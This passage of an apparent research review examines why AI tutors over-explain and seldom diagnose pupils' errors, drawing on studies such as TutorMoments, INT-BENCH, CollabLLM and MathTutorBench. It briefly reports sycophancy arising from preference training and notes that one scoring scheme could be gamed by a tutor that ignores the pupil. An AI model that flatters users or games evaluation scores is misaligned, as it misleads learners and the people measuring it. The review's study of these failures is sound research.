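Sharma and colleagues also found that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source. When they optimised replies more heavily against the preference model, some forms of sycophancy grew and others shrank.

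### Does preference training make models ask less?

The 2023 experiments by Shaikh and colleagues came closest to testing the account directly. The researchers took real conversations between two people, cut them off before each message from the more expert person, and had a model write that message instead. They then counted three kinds of message: clarifications, which check what the other person meant; follow-ups, which ask for more about what they said; and acknowledgements, which only show understanding ("I see"). Because the model had the same preceding conversation as the person, they could compare how often each used these kinds of message and whether they used them in the same places.

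In one set of conversations, taken from online English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the human teachers (11.6% of messages against 12.0%), but it asked for clarification much less often (0.6% against 3.8%). In one lesson, a student says that she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks whether she means a head girl, while the model congratulates her on her big responsibility.

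To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers turned to Mistral 7B, a small model whose weights are public. They first trained it on example dialogues from UltraChat and then on preferences from another public dataset, UltraFeedback. For the second stage they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage, and tested them on conversations in which one person gives another emotional support. These are the shares of the supporter's messages that contained each move:

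| Move | Human supporters | After example dialogues | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |

The main result is that as preference training went on, the timing of the model's follow-ups, clarifications and acknowledgements matched people's less closely. The correlation between this match and the amount of preference training was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements. The amount of training on example dialogues had no such effect.

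The raw frequencies only partly support this account. Follow-up questions became rarer, though the margins of error overlap. Clarifications became slightly more common, but the numbers are so small that the change may be due to chance. The model was also well below human levels before preference training began, with about two-thirds of the final gap in follow-up questions and all of the gap in clarifications already present. Human ratings may have contributed indirectly to that earlier gap too, since ChatGPT generated the UltraChat dialogues, and a model trained on them could inherit habits that ChatGPT learned from raters.

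The researchers then found a plausible cause in the preference data. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A language model, not people, had made those judgements, so Shaikh and colleagues also tested another group's models, which had been trained on human feedback. After this training, the models used the three moves 7% to 12% less often, depending on the training method, and their agreement with people on where to use them fell by about 40%.

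Telling a model to ask more questions did not restore good timing. When researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, one and a half times the human supporters' rate. It agreed more with the supporters on when to ask, but still less than two people agree with each other. Its few clarifying questions matched the human ones less often than chance would predict.

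### How often models ask in ordinary use

The 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues is often cited for finding that models are three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up. Both figures are easy to misread. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, for instance, applies the sixteenfold figure to clarification instead of follow-ups.

More importantly, the figures compare AI assistants with their users, who have a different role in the conversation. The study's example of a follow-up is a user asking "Can you make it longer?", which an assistant has little reason to say. Users of AI assistants clarified in 6% of their messages and the assistants in 2%, but people playing the assistant also clarified in 2% of theirs. So these figures aren't evidence that models clarify less than human assistants do. Models may still clarify less than they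 need to, since 18% of users' messages to AI assistants corrected a misunderstanding, compared with 3% when the assistant was a person.

The same researchers built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. Some are complete requests and others leave out something essential, such as a block of code with no instruction. A model passes if it asks a question when one is needed and otherwise does the task. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. The reasoning model o3-mini did no better, because it started working on the problem without checking what it was.

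These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The RIFTS researchers also picked messages they predicted would lead to trouble, based on chats with older OpenAI models. Even so, a small model improved to 54% when a second program told it which conversations called for a question, so it could evidently ask questions but needed help to recognise when.

### Rewards that look several turns ahead

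If single-reply ratings are the problem, scoring whole conversations should help. Wu, Galley and colleagues tried this in *CollabLLM* (2025). For each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continued the conversation several times. The reply's reward depended on whether the task succeeded in those conversations, how much text the user had to read and how interactive the exchange was. A question could therefore be rewarded for leading to better work later.

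The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it with simulated users on writing documents, coding and solving maths problems. On average, it performed 18.5% better on the tasks than the comparison models, and a language model judged its conversations 46.3% more interactive. In a trial with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

This is good evidence that the reward's short horizon contributes to the lack of questions, since extending it made the model more willing to ask. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because the model asked questions to find out what the user wanted, and success in the maths task meant reaching the right answer together. A tutor could do very well on that measure while the student learned nothing, and saving the user 10% of their time doesn't help them learn if they needed that time to think. To favour diagnosis,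 a reward would have to measure what the student can do alone after the conversation ends.

### When people rate the tutoring itself

Teachers are one group of raters who don't always prefer complete answers. Google's LearnLM Team tested this in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). It asked 189 educators to play students in 49 scenarios and talk to two models in turn without knowing which they were. A pool of 206 educators and other experts then read and judged the resulting 1,333 match-ups. The models were Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3 and two versions of GPT-4o.

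Excluding ties, the expert readers judged Gemini the better tutor in 61% of its match-ups with ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and in a larger share of those with the other models. The educators and experts criticized the rival models for giving direct solutions and exhaustive replies that skipped the learning. One mathematics teacher complained that GPT-4o had given the student the answers, whereas Gemini got an unwilling student to do some work.

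But when the educators were playing the student and rated which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal, Gemini and ChatGPT-4o tied. One of them wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good as a tutor. The ratings that companies collect from users are more like the judgements the educators made as students than those they made as teachers. The tie also limits the argument, because even when playing the student, these raters didn't prefer the model that gave more away. They were adults with teaching experience imagining what a student would want, and real students might have been less patient.

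Google was testing its own product, after building teaching skills into it, and Gemini may have been rated higher partly for other qualities. Still, the result shows that ratings can favour a tutor for withholding the full answer, provided the raters know about teaching and are asked to judge it. The problem would then be who rates the answers and what they are asked, rather than training on ratings itself.

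In *TeachingCoach*, Molnar, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished what people like from what they think they learned. Their chatbot advises university instructors on classroom problems, such as difficulty holding students' attention. They trained it to identify the problem and explore the reasons before suggesting a strategy, much as a diagnosing tutor would. Forty-one instructors discussed the same problem with this chatbot and with one running on GPT-4o mini, spending up to ten minutes with each.

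21 instructors preferred the standard chatbot and 13 preferred the one that diagnosed first. When asked which had taught them more, 18 named the one that diagnosed first and 13 named the standard one. Only 39% gave the same answer to both questions. If the remaining instructors named neither chatbot, about 34% of answers would have matched by chance, so instructors' preferences barely predicted which chatbot they thought had taught them more. Instructors liked the standard chatbot for its speed and many suggestions, though some found the suggestions overwhelming. Some found the chatbot that diagnosed first slow, and others said its questions had made them reflect.

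That fits the account well, but the study was small, and its users were professionals looking for advice, not pupils with a wrong answer. It also measured learning by self-report instead of a test. The two chatbots ran on different models, so some instructors may have preferred the standard one because its advice was better.

### Other explanations

The simplest alternative is that students get explanations because they ask for them. If a student types "explain how to do 52 − 17", a model that explains it is following instructions. Research on help-seeking distinguishes students who want just enough help to carry on from students who want someone else to do the task. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* points out that in an open chat the second group can ignore a tutor's question without seeming rude, which would be harder with a person. In one conversation from its data, the chatbot kept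 giving hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

This probably accounts for many explanations in real use, but it can't account for those that students didn't request. The Allen Institute for AI's *tutormoments preview* describes a test that puts an AI model in the tutor's place at key moments from real tutoring transcripts. With minimal instructions, the models often gave more support than the moment called for. They adapted much better when the instructions spelled out what the test assessed. So over-helping is partly what models do by default when nobody has told them what kind of help to give. That default comes from training, but neither finding shows whether it comes from the ratings or from the text the models were trained on earlier.

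When a student gives only the answer "45", a model can't see the thinking behind it, so any explanation it gives has to be generic. But missing information gives a tutor more reason to ask a question, so it can't by itself account for why the model explains instead. There must also be some reason not to ask, such as a reward that ignores later turns or a student who is likely to leave.

A model might also fail to detect that it lacks the information. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that this may stem from a limited ability to reason about other people's beliefs. The RIFTS result fits this possibility, since the small model did much better when another program detected that information was missing. If models do fail in this way, rewarding them for asking questions would not be enough, because they would ask at the wrong moments, as GPT-3.5 did when instructed to ask more.

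The cleanest way to separate these explanations would be to give the same tutoring tasks to one model before and after general preference training. No one appears to have published such a comparison. The closest work on tutoring is *The learner who does not learn* (2026), in which trained educators compared a model's replies before and after further training without knowing which were which. But that training corrected the model's weakest decisions on a measure of teaching, so it says nothing about what ordinary ratings do. (According to the paper's subtitle, it made the tutoring worse.)

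The missing experiment would not be difficult, because some developers of open models release a separate version from each stage of training. Researchers could show every version the same wrong answers, such as 52 − 17 = 45, and count how often each one asks a question that would distinguish between the possible errors. They would have to include the version that has only been through pretraining, prompted with a few sample dialogues so that it responds in conversation. If that version already explains as readily as the finished model, the tendency to explain comes mainly from the pretraining text, and the ratings would have to be changed to actively discourage it.

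## Tests with simulated students: how much models talk and how soon they help

Three tests from 2025 and 2026 used simulated students to measure how much models say, whether their help suits the moment and how early they offer it. In all three, most models given little guidance did too much of the student's work. The tests depend on the simulated student to very different degrees, so some of their findings are more reliable than others.

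### How much the tutor says

Perczel and colleagues compared chat models with human tutors at Polygence, a company that pairs students with PhD-level mentors for research projects lasting four to six months. Two of the three researchers run the company, and the third, from Stanford, worked on the study as a consultant outside her university duties. The figures for human tutors come from 80,000 hours of tutoring data.

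To test the tutor models, the researchers simulated students who talked like Polygence's own. They trained Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on the students' side of a large sample of transcripts, each labeled with a project number. When given one of those numbers, the trained model imitated the student from that project. The researchers also gave it a list of everything the student had revealed about themselves. Ten simulated students then talked to each tutor model, typically ten times each, for 100 conversations per model.

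Polygence checked the simulated student against 71 real students who had earlier used a project tutor it had built on GPT-4. Those students wrote 10.5% of the words in their chats, in turns of about 26 words. When Gemini played the student without the extra training, it wrote 22.2% of the words, in turns of 66. Training brought it closer to the real students. But the check covered only talking time, turn length and number of questions, not whether the simulated student makes mistakes or learns as a real one does.

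| Measure | Human tutors | Most models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that contains a question | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Student's background uncovered | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding skill before a coding project | nearly always | 50–80% of the time |

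The finding on talking time is the best supported, because the real students' 10.5% share falls within the range for simulated students. The real students' turns with GPT-4 were about as long as other students' turns with human tutors, so their share fell because GPT-4 wrote so much. Their share and turn length together imply that GPT-4 wrote more than 200 words a turn.

Over a whole conversation, though, models may not use many more words than people do. A human tutor who takes half of 155 turns, at 72 words each, uses about 5,600 words. A model in the middle of both ranges uses about 6,200. The main difference is that the student gets about 27 chances to speak with the model and 78 with the human tutor.

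Part of that difference comes from the setting. Polygence's tutors spoke on video calls booked for an hour, while the models wrote text. People usually speak in shorter turns than they write, and a booked hour keeps a conversation going after the main question has been answered. A comparison with human tutors typing in a chat window would have been fairer.

The figure for questions leaves out turns without a question, so it measures how many questions a model asks at once, not how often it asks any. Models ask several at once, which leaves the student to choose one. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o asked about 1.3 questions at a time, but later OpenAI models went back to three or four.

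The 40–45% for background looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted everything the original tutor had learned about the student as 100%. No second human tutor took the same test. They acknowledge that even the most skilled teacher would score below 100%, since every conversation brings out different facts. "Background" also includes goals, motivation and skills such as coding, so a model could uncover all of it without working out why a student got something wrong.

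Perczel and colleagues looked more directly at diagnosis in some informal tests. They tried the learning modes of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's chatbots dozens of times, on topics from quadratic equations to Latin. When the tester acted confused, Claude and Gemini kept rephrasing and re-explaining, and did little to find the source of the confusion. OpenAI's chatbot gave away answers with little prompting. These are impressions, reported without counts, from people whose company sells human tutoring.

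The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on the human tutors' side of the transcripts, and called the result TeachLM. Students' talking time doubled, conversations had 50% more turns, and both models moved closer to the human figures on all six measures. Turn length and the number of questions changed quickly, but learning to uncover a student's background took much more training, and the models still missed a good deal of it.

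So training can make a model less long-winded. But a model trained on transcripts will naturally resemble them, and four of the six measures describe only the rhythm of the conversation. The only people to try TeachLM were staff pretending to be students. An earlier randomised trial at Polygence linked more student talk to greater academic confidence and satisfaction, which is some reason to value it. Perczel and colleagues don't report any effect on learning, however.

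### Whether the help suits the moment

A tutor can say little and still give the wrong help, so TutorMoments, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) test mentioned earlier, compares a model's behaviour with what experienced teachers think a particular pupil needed. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues describe building it from 462 transcripts of online one-to-one sessions, nearly all in maths, with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. The tutors were trained volunteers and college students.

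Teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments when the tutor made the task easier or pushed the pupil to think harder, or should have. Usually three or four teachers then wrote about each moment, and the researchers classified it by the majority view. By this measure, 738 moments called for scaffolding (making the task easier) and 260 for what the researchers call rigour, such as asking a pupil to explain a correct answer or try a harder problem. The rest had no clear majority for either. The researchers replayed 520 moments, including all 260 for rigour and a random 260 for scaffolding.

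The teachers often disagreed. In moments where more than one gave a view, they were unanimous 68% of the time on whether to scaffold and 63% of the time on whether to push. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since two people tossing coins agree half the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to real differences in judgement and partly to teachers having different points in the conversation in mind. Either way, even a perfect tutor would sometimes depart from the majority view.

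For each moment, the teachers also chose the point where the model takes over from the human tutor. This point always comes just after the pupil has spoken, and early enough that the model isn't bound to the human tutor's approach. In an example from Ai2's announcement of the test, *TutorMoments* (2026), a tutor asked what 4/4 means and the pupil could only repeat "four fourths". The human tutor then supplied the rule that a number over itself equals 1. The model instead asked the pupil to imagine a pizza cut into four and say what they would have with all four pieces.

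Each replay lasts five turns, three from the model and two from a simulated pupil. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the pupil, with a description of the real child's behaviour and the full original transcript. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then describes what the tutor did, in the style of the teachers' notes, and a series of prompts turns the description into three yes-or-no judgements: whether the tutor scaffolded, whether it pushed for rigour and whether it over-helped. They produce three scores:

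- **Suitable scaffolding** is the share of scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolded without over-helping.
- **Suitable rigour** is the share of rigour moments in which it pushed the pupil without over-helping.
- **No over-help** is the share of all 520 moments in which it avoided doing too much.

The researchers tested every model with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The detailed prompt explained the choice between supporting and challenging a pupil, and warned that over-helping was the most common failure in tutoring. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the plain prompt first, then the figure for the detailed one.

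| Tutor | Suitable scaffolding | Suitable rigour | No over-help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% → 83% | 8% → 79% | 44% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% → 88% | 16% → 65% | 60% → 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% → 71% | 9% → 49% | 38% → 62% |
| GPT 5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
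| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% → 74% | 2% → 40% | 19% → 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 over-helped in more than four-fifths of the moments, and two of the seven models avoided over-help more often than the human tutors did. With the detailed prompt, all seven did. This doesn't show that the models are better tutors than people. Ai2 points out that the teachers were looking for moments when tutoring could have gone better, so the sample overrepresents the human tutors' mistakes.

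The scores for rigour are the least reliable. When Zhang and colleagues compared the scoring model with teachers' notes on sessions set aside for the comparison, it detected 90% of the tutors' attempts at scaffolding but only 55% of their pushes for rigour, so the plain-prompt scores for rigour may be too low. Some of the rise with the detailed prompt may come from blunt questions such as "How do you know?" being easier to detect than subtler pushes, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. The scoring model's instructions also describe over-help in much the same terms as the detailed prompt, so that prompt partly gives the tutor the scoring criteria.

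A tutor could also score well without paying attention to the pupil, because there is no penalty for adding a push in a scaffolding moment or a hint in a rigour moment. A tutor that gave a small hint and then asked for an explanation in every replay could get full marks on all three scores.

Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem and added a measure of whether tutors behave differently in the two kinds of moment. They sorted the tutors' actions into types, such as explaining or asking for a justification, and compared the mix in scaffolding moments, *S*, with the mix in rigour moments, *R*:

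D(S‖R) = Σ S(i) log[S(i)/R(i)]

Here S(i) and R(i) are the shares of actions of type *i*. The result is zero if the tutor uses the same mix of actions in both cases, and grows as the mixes diverge. Human tutors scored about 0.18. GPT 5.5 scored 0.12 with the detailed prompt and 0.05 with the plain one. With the plain prompt, it used nearly the same mix of actions whatever the pupil needed.

Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 0.17 to 0.18, even though its rigour score quadrupled. It seems to have improved mostly by asking for more in every kind of moment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did learn to distinguish these kinds of moment from the detailed prompt, rising from 0.14 to 0.31. Most models relied heavily on asking pupils to justify their answers, which they did about three to five times as often as human tutors. Human tutors were much more likely to let the pupil work alone.

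### How soon models step in

In TutorMoments the model has to reply, so the test can't show whether it would have been better to stay silent. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with a benchmark called INT-BENCH. A small language model plays the student and works through a problem in writing. A second model, the teacher, has the solution and sees the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher can wait for more or send a single message, which ends its part. The student then continues with the message in view.

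In a second version, the teacher sees the whole attempt and whether the final answer was right, then decides whether and where it would have stepped in. The researchers ran both versions with four teacher models on 1,500 problems, 500 each in mathematics, code debugging, and brain teasers. Without help, the student solved 43% of them.

When the teacher models read an attempt piece by piece, they stepped in on 90% of attempts, on average after 18% of the reasoning. When they saw the whole attempt first, they stepped in on 54%, and chose a point just over halfway through. Much of the extra help was unnecessary. Reading piece by piece, GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B interrupted all of them. When models saw the whole attempt first, they interrupted fewer than 3% of such attempts.

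GPT-5.2 usually stepped in too early to be reacting to a mistake. On the code problems it helped after about 50 characters, the length of a short sentence. When Teo and colleagues showed it 300 characters at a time, it helped after about 300, so it was stepping in after one piece, whatever the size. In one brain teaser, the word BEETROOT changes letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the solution is "be true to yourself". The student had written only that the sequence starts with "BEETRO" when GPT-5.2 told the student to read the first and last words aloud and spelled out the phrase they make.

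A capable model can be more patient than GPT-5.2, as Gemini 3 Flash was, at least in mathematics. It stepped in on 37% of those problems, and on only 13% of the ones the student would have solved.

The test's design makes some interruptions likely, because a model that reads an attempt piece by piece has many chances to step in. A model with a 10% chance of stepping in after each piece would interrupt 88% of attempts that ran to 20 pieces. This could explain some of the results for the models that waited longer, but not for GPT-5.2, which usually stepped in at the first or second opportunity.

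Teo and colleagues also gave the teacher's role to 50 people recruited online, each of whom worked through six of 30 brain teasers. Half read the attempts piece by piece, and half saw each whole attempt first. The people who read piece by piece stepped in on 74% of attempts, compared with 94% for the models on the same puzzles. They also waited longer to step in, until 74% of the way through on average, compared with 24% for the models. They revealed the full solution in 5% of their messages and came close in another 30%, compared with 14% and 45% for the models.

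More than half of the participants had never taught, so the study compares the models with ordinary adults. Participants also had a reason to wait that the models lacked, because reading on took one key press and helping meant typing a message. Puzzles like these may make people want to see whether the student can solve them, too.

When both saw the whole attempt first, models stepped in slightly less often than people, on 71% of attempts compared with 79%. In this setup, models never sent a message on the six puzzles that the student solved alone, while people did so 40% of the time. Some people praised the student, but others pointed out a faulty step on the way to the right answer. A tutor that checks only the answer would miss such a step. For example, it would not notice that a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger if the problem was 67 − 24, where that method gives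 the right answer.

The models' early help raised the student's score. When a model stepped in, the student's answer changed from wrong to right in 25.5% of attempts and from right to wrong in 5.4%. On the code problems, the student gained more when it had to answer immediately after the message (24 percentage points) than when it could keep reasoning (17 points). Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages contained so much of the solution that the student only had to copy it.

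To test transfer, they gave the student 100 new problems in each subject, which needed the same skills as the earlier problem. The student attempted them with no record of the earlier problem, with a record of its own unaided attempt, or with a record that included the teacher's message. Seeing the teacher's message changed its accuracy by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in code and +4 in brain teasers, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

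This is weak evidence that the help was bad teaching. The student model's parameters never changed, so it could "learn" only by reading about the earlier problem before starting the new one. Reading its own attempt, marked right or wrong, didn't help it either, and a student that gains nothing from any kind of experience can't be used to find out which kind of help teaches more. Teo and colleagues didn't test whether the people's messages transferred any better.

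### A default or a limit?

The TutorMoments scores support the earlier point that over-help is partly a default behavior. Describing the trade-off in the prompt cut GPT 5.5's rate of over-help from 83% to 33%, so the model is able to hold back. This is encouraging for companies that write their own instructions for a tutor. It is less useful to a student who opens a general chatbot and types "can you tutor me?", which is even vaguer than the plain prompt.

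Instructions made no such difference in INT-BENCH. Teo and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to step in only if truly necessary, then tried a longer prompt that put independent reasoning ahead of quick answers. The model still stepped in on every code problem after about 50 characters. They tested these instructions only with this model and on code, so other models might have responded better.

The two results can both be right because the tests measure different things. In TutorMoments, the model has a long conversation to draw on and must reply, so the prompt changes what kind of help it gives. The model in INT-BENCH must decide whether to wait after reading almost nothing. GPT-5.2 could hold back when it already had information showing that the student would succeed, but it didn't wait to get that information, even though waiting carried no penalty. GPT-3.5 had similar trouble with timing when Shaikh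 and colleagues told it to ask more questions.

Polygence's experience also suggests that prompts have limits. Its instructions for the GPT-4 project tutor grew to between 500 and 1,000 words, and the model followed only some of them. Splitting the work into smaller stages with shorter prompts helped, but the tutor still didn't reliably avoid long blocks of text or vary its questions. This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons, because GPT-4 is much older than the models in TutorMoments and Polygence went on to develop a trained alternative.

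### What simulated students leave out

Simulated students are worst at reproducing a particular student's mistakes, which is what diagnosis needs most. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real online chats between tutors and middle-school pupils about maths problems and had models write each of the pupil's messages, given the conversation up to that point. When the real pupil had made an error, models that were simply told to act as a student made the same error no more than about 3% of the time. Giving the models a summary of how the pupil behaved in the whole conversation raised this to only 19%. Training on real pupils' messages made the models' style much more realistic, but they reproduced just 5% to 8% of the errors.

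Nobody could predict every mistake a child will make, so even a perfect simulation would score well below 100%. But the instructed models also gave too many correct answers. Suppose a simulated pupil has written 52 − 17 = 45 by taking the smaller digit from the larger, and the tutor asks it to try 54 − 28. A real pupil with that misconception would answer 34. If the simulated pupil loses the misconception and correctly answers 26, a good diagnostic question will seem useless, while any generic explanation will seem to have worked.

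*StudentSim* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox". A capable model told to act as a learner who knows only part of the subject still draws on its full knowledge and tends to be helpful. Teachers in the research it reviews found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and inconsistent from one turn to the next. Simulated students also write too much. In the chats that Scarlatos and colleagues studied, real pupils averaged about four words a message, while models shown an example conversation averaged eleven. Polygence's students spoke 23 words at a time with their human tutors, so a simulation trained on those conversations may poorly represent younger pupils doing maths problems.

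Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, argue that such faults tend to make the tutor look better than it is, because the simulated student is easier to teach or responds well to what the test rewards. Only ten of the 88 studies they reviewed measured learning in people, and only one of those ten met their standard for evidence of transfer or lasting memory.

These faults affect some of the findings here less than others. In TutorMoments, the model's first reply answers a real child, and only the next two depend on the simulation. Zhang and colleagues noticed in trial runs that their simulated pupils succeeded unnaturally often, so they score only the tutor. In INT-BENCH, the teacher's decision to step in comes before any reaction from the student, but the student's reasoning is much tidier than a child's would be. TeachLM's figures for conversation length and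 for how much the tutor learns about the student's background depend on the simulated student throughout.

A simulated student also keeps replying for as long as the test runs, whereas a real one may demand the answer or leave.

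## Whether models can find the error when asked to

When a tutor starts explaining at once, its response doesn't show whether it could have found the pupil's error. Researchers have therefore tested this directly by asking models to find errors that are already known.

These exercises vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose a shop has 52 apples, sells 17 and packs the rest in bags of five. A pupil works out the number of bags by writing 52 − 17 = 45, then 45 ÷ 5 = 9. The easiest task is to say whether the solution is right. A model can do this without reading the working, by solving the problem itself and comparing its answer, 7, with the pupil's. To find the first wrong step, it has to check each line against the pupil's previous line, because both 45 and 9 differ from the figures in a correct solution but only the subtraction is wrong.

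Naming the misconception is harder still, and nobody could do it with certainty here because two different subtraction errors produce 45. The last task is to write a reply that addresses the error or helps the tutor find out which one the learner made.

### Right or wrong, and at which step

Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) studied the second task in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors with Large Language Model Tutors*. Teachers marked the first wrong step in about 1,000 solutions to maths problems. Models of the time could solve such problems well but had trouble finding the mistake. When the researchers added a separate check of the solution and gave its result to the model writing the reply, the replies were better aimed at the student's error and contained fewer false statements.

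Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, built those solutions into a set of seven tests. Two cover subject knowledge: solving word problems and breaking a solution into guiding questions. Another three cover the student's work. The model judges whether a solution is correct, finds its first mistake, or works out the right answer after reading a conversation in which the student got it wrong. In the last two, the model writes the tutor's next reply, with either a short prompt or one that lists good tutoring behaviour. These are the main results for six of the eight models:

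| Model | Solves the problem | Judges the solution (F1) | Finds the first mistake | Solves after student's wrong attempt | Reply beats teacher's (short prompt) | Reply beats teacher's (detailed prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.67 | 37% | 84% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 0.75 | 57% | 74% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 0.71 | 56% | 19% | 63% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 0.67 | 41% | 13% | 64% | 63% |
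| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 0.43 | 47% | 49% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 0.05 | 39% | 23% | 39% | 39% |

LearnLM is Google's model for teaching, and SocraticLM is a tutor trained from Qwen2.5-Math. (The paper's results list GPT-4o, but its description of the models names the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

The scores for judging solutions are worse than they look. F1 combines the share of wrong solutions a model catches with how often it is right when it flags one. Half of the 2,004 solutions are correct, so a program that called every solution wrong would score 0.67, the same as GPT-4o. (This assumes F1 measures how well a model catches wrong solutions, as SocraticLM's near-zero score suggests.) The test of finding the first mistake also seems to include the correct solutions. If so, a program that always answered "no mistake" would be right half the time, which is more often than GPT-4o was.

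The wrong solutions came from simulated students. Real children leave out steps and cross things out, so a model's score on their work could be quite different.

A model that can solve nine problems in ten may still fail to follow a pupil's working. Solving a problem takes only one method, and the model can choose a familiar one, but checking a pupil's solution means following the pupil's method. The model has to accept the pupil's 45 for the moment, for example, to check whether 45 ÷ 5 is 9. If it compares the pupil's lines with its own solution instead, it may reject a sound method because it would have used another, or accept a faulty line because it looks like one of its own.

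A student's wrong solution can also impair the model's own reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of problems presented alone but only 19% of those presented in a conversation with a student's wrong answer. The two sets of problems were not identical, but GPT-4o's score fell by only six points, so harder problems are unlikely to explain Llama's drop.

Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested seven models on steps in logic proofs and found that models both accepted wrong steps and rejected valid ones. The researchers could list every valid step from each of 516 starting points, so they could separate wrong steps from valid but less direct ones. All seven models almost always recognised the best step, but Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71% of the wrong steps, and Llama 3 rejected 91% of the valid but less direct ones. GPT-4.1 made both errors, accepting 29% of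 the former and rejecting 39% of the latter. The models always saw an expert's next step, and adding the reasoning behind it made almost no difference.

The researchers conclude that the models lack the ability rather than the information. However, each model judged steps it had produced while playing the student. If a model has just misapplied a rule, it may well misapply it again when checking the result. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models catch their own errors than of whether they catch a student's, which could be easier to spot.

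### Naming the misconception

To name a misconception, a model has to choose between explanations that may differ only slightly. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) studied this task using 922 real conversations from an online learning platform. Each followed a multiple-choice maths question, and a human tutor had labelled the student's misconception. Most of the 546 different labels occurred only once, and the researchers tested their system on labels it had not seen in training.

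The system works in three stages:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads the question, the student's answer and the conversation, and writes a short guess at the misconception.
2. **Retrieve.** A smaller model converts the guess and every label into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system keeps the labels closest to the guess.
3. **Rerank.** A language model puts those few labels in order, and the first becomes the diagnosis.

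The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 all 546 labels at once and asked for the ten likeliest. It ranked the right label first less often than keyword matching did. Claude did much better within the three-stage system, where the last stage moved the correct label to first place in 73 of 229 cases. A much smaller open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, got the best results overall after training on the tutors' labels. A model's poor score may therefore partly reflect how researchers pose the task, since few teachers could pick reliably from 546 descriptions at once either.

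Misconception labels with similar wording can describe different mathematical errors. One student thought that the gradient of a line was the point where it crosses the y-axis. The system diagnosed the student as taking the gradient to be the horizontal change. Both are misconceptions about gradients, but a lesson on dividing the vertical change by the horizontal change would not show this student that they had confused the gradient with the y-intercept.

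In some cases the human label is no more certain than the model's. One student answered 14 when asked for 7². The tutor labelled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14. They would give different answers for 7³, where doubling gives 14 and multiplying by the exponent gives 21. The tutor in this conversation explained that 7² means 7 × 7, got the answer 49 and ended the session without trying another problem, so nothing the student wrote favours one label over the other.

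Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which the tutor had rated the misconception at least 75% likely. That makes sense for training, but it removes many of the cases in which a good tutor would hold off on naming a misconception. A system trained this way also learns to produce a label every time, because "ask another question" isn't one of the options.

### From a diagnosis to a reply

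A correct diagnosis helps a student only if it changes the tutor's reply. Adak and colleagues warn that what a system learns about a student may never affect what it does next. *MathTutorBench* can't detect this failure, because it scores diagnosis and replies separately.

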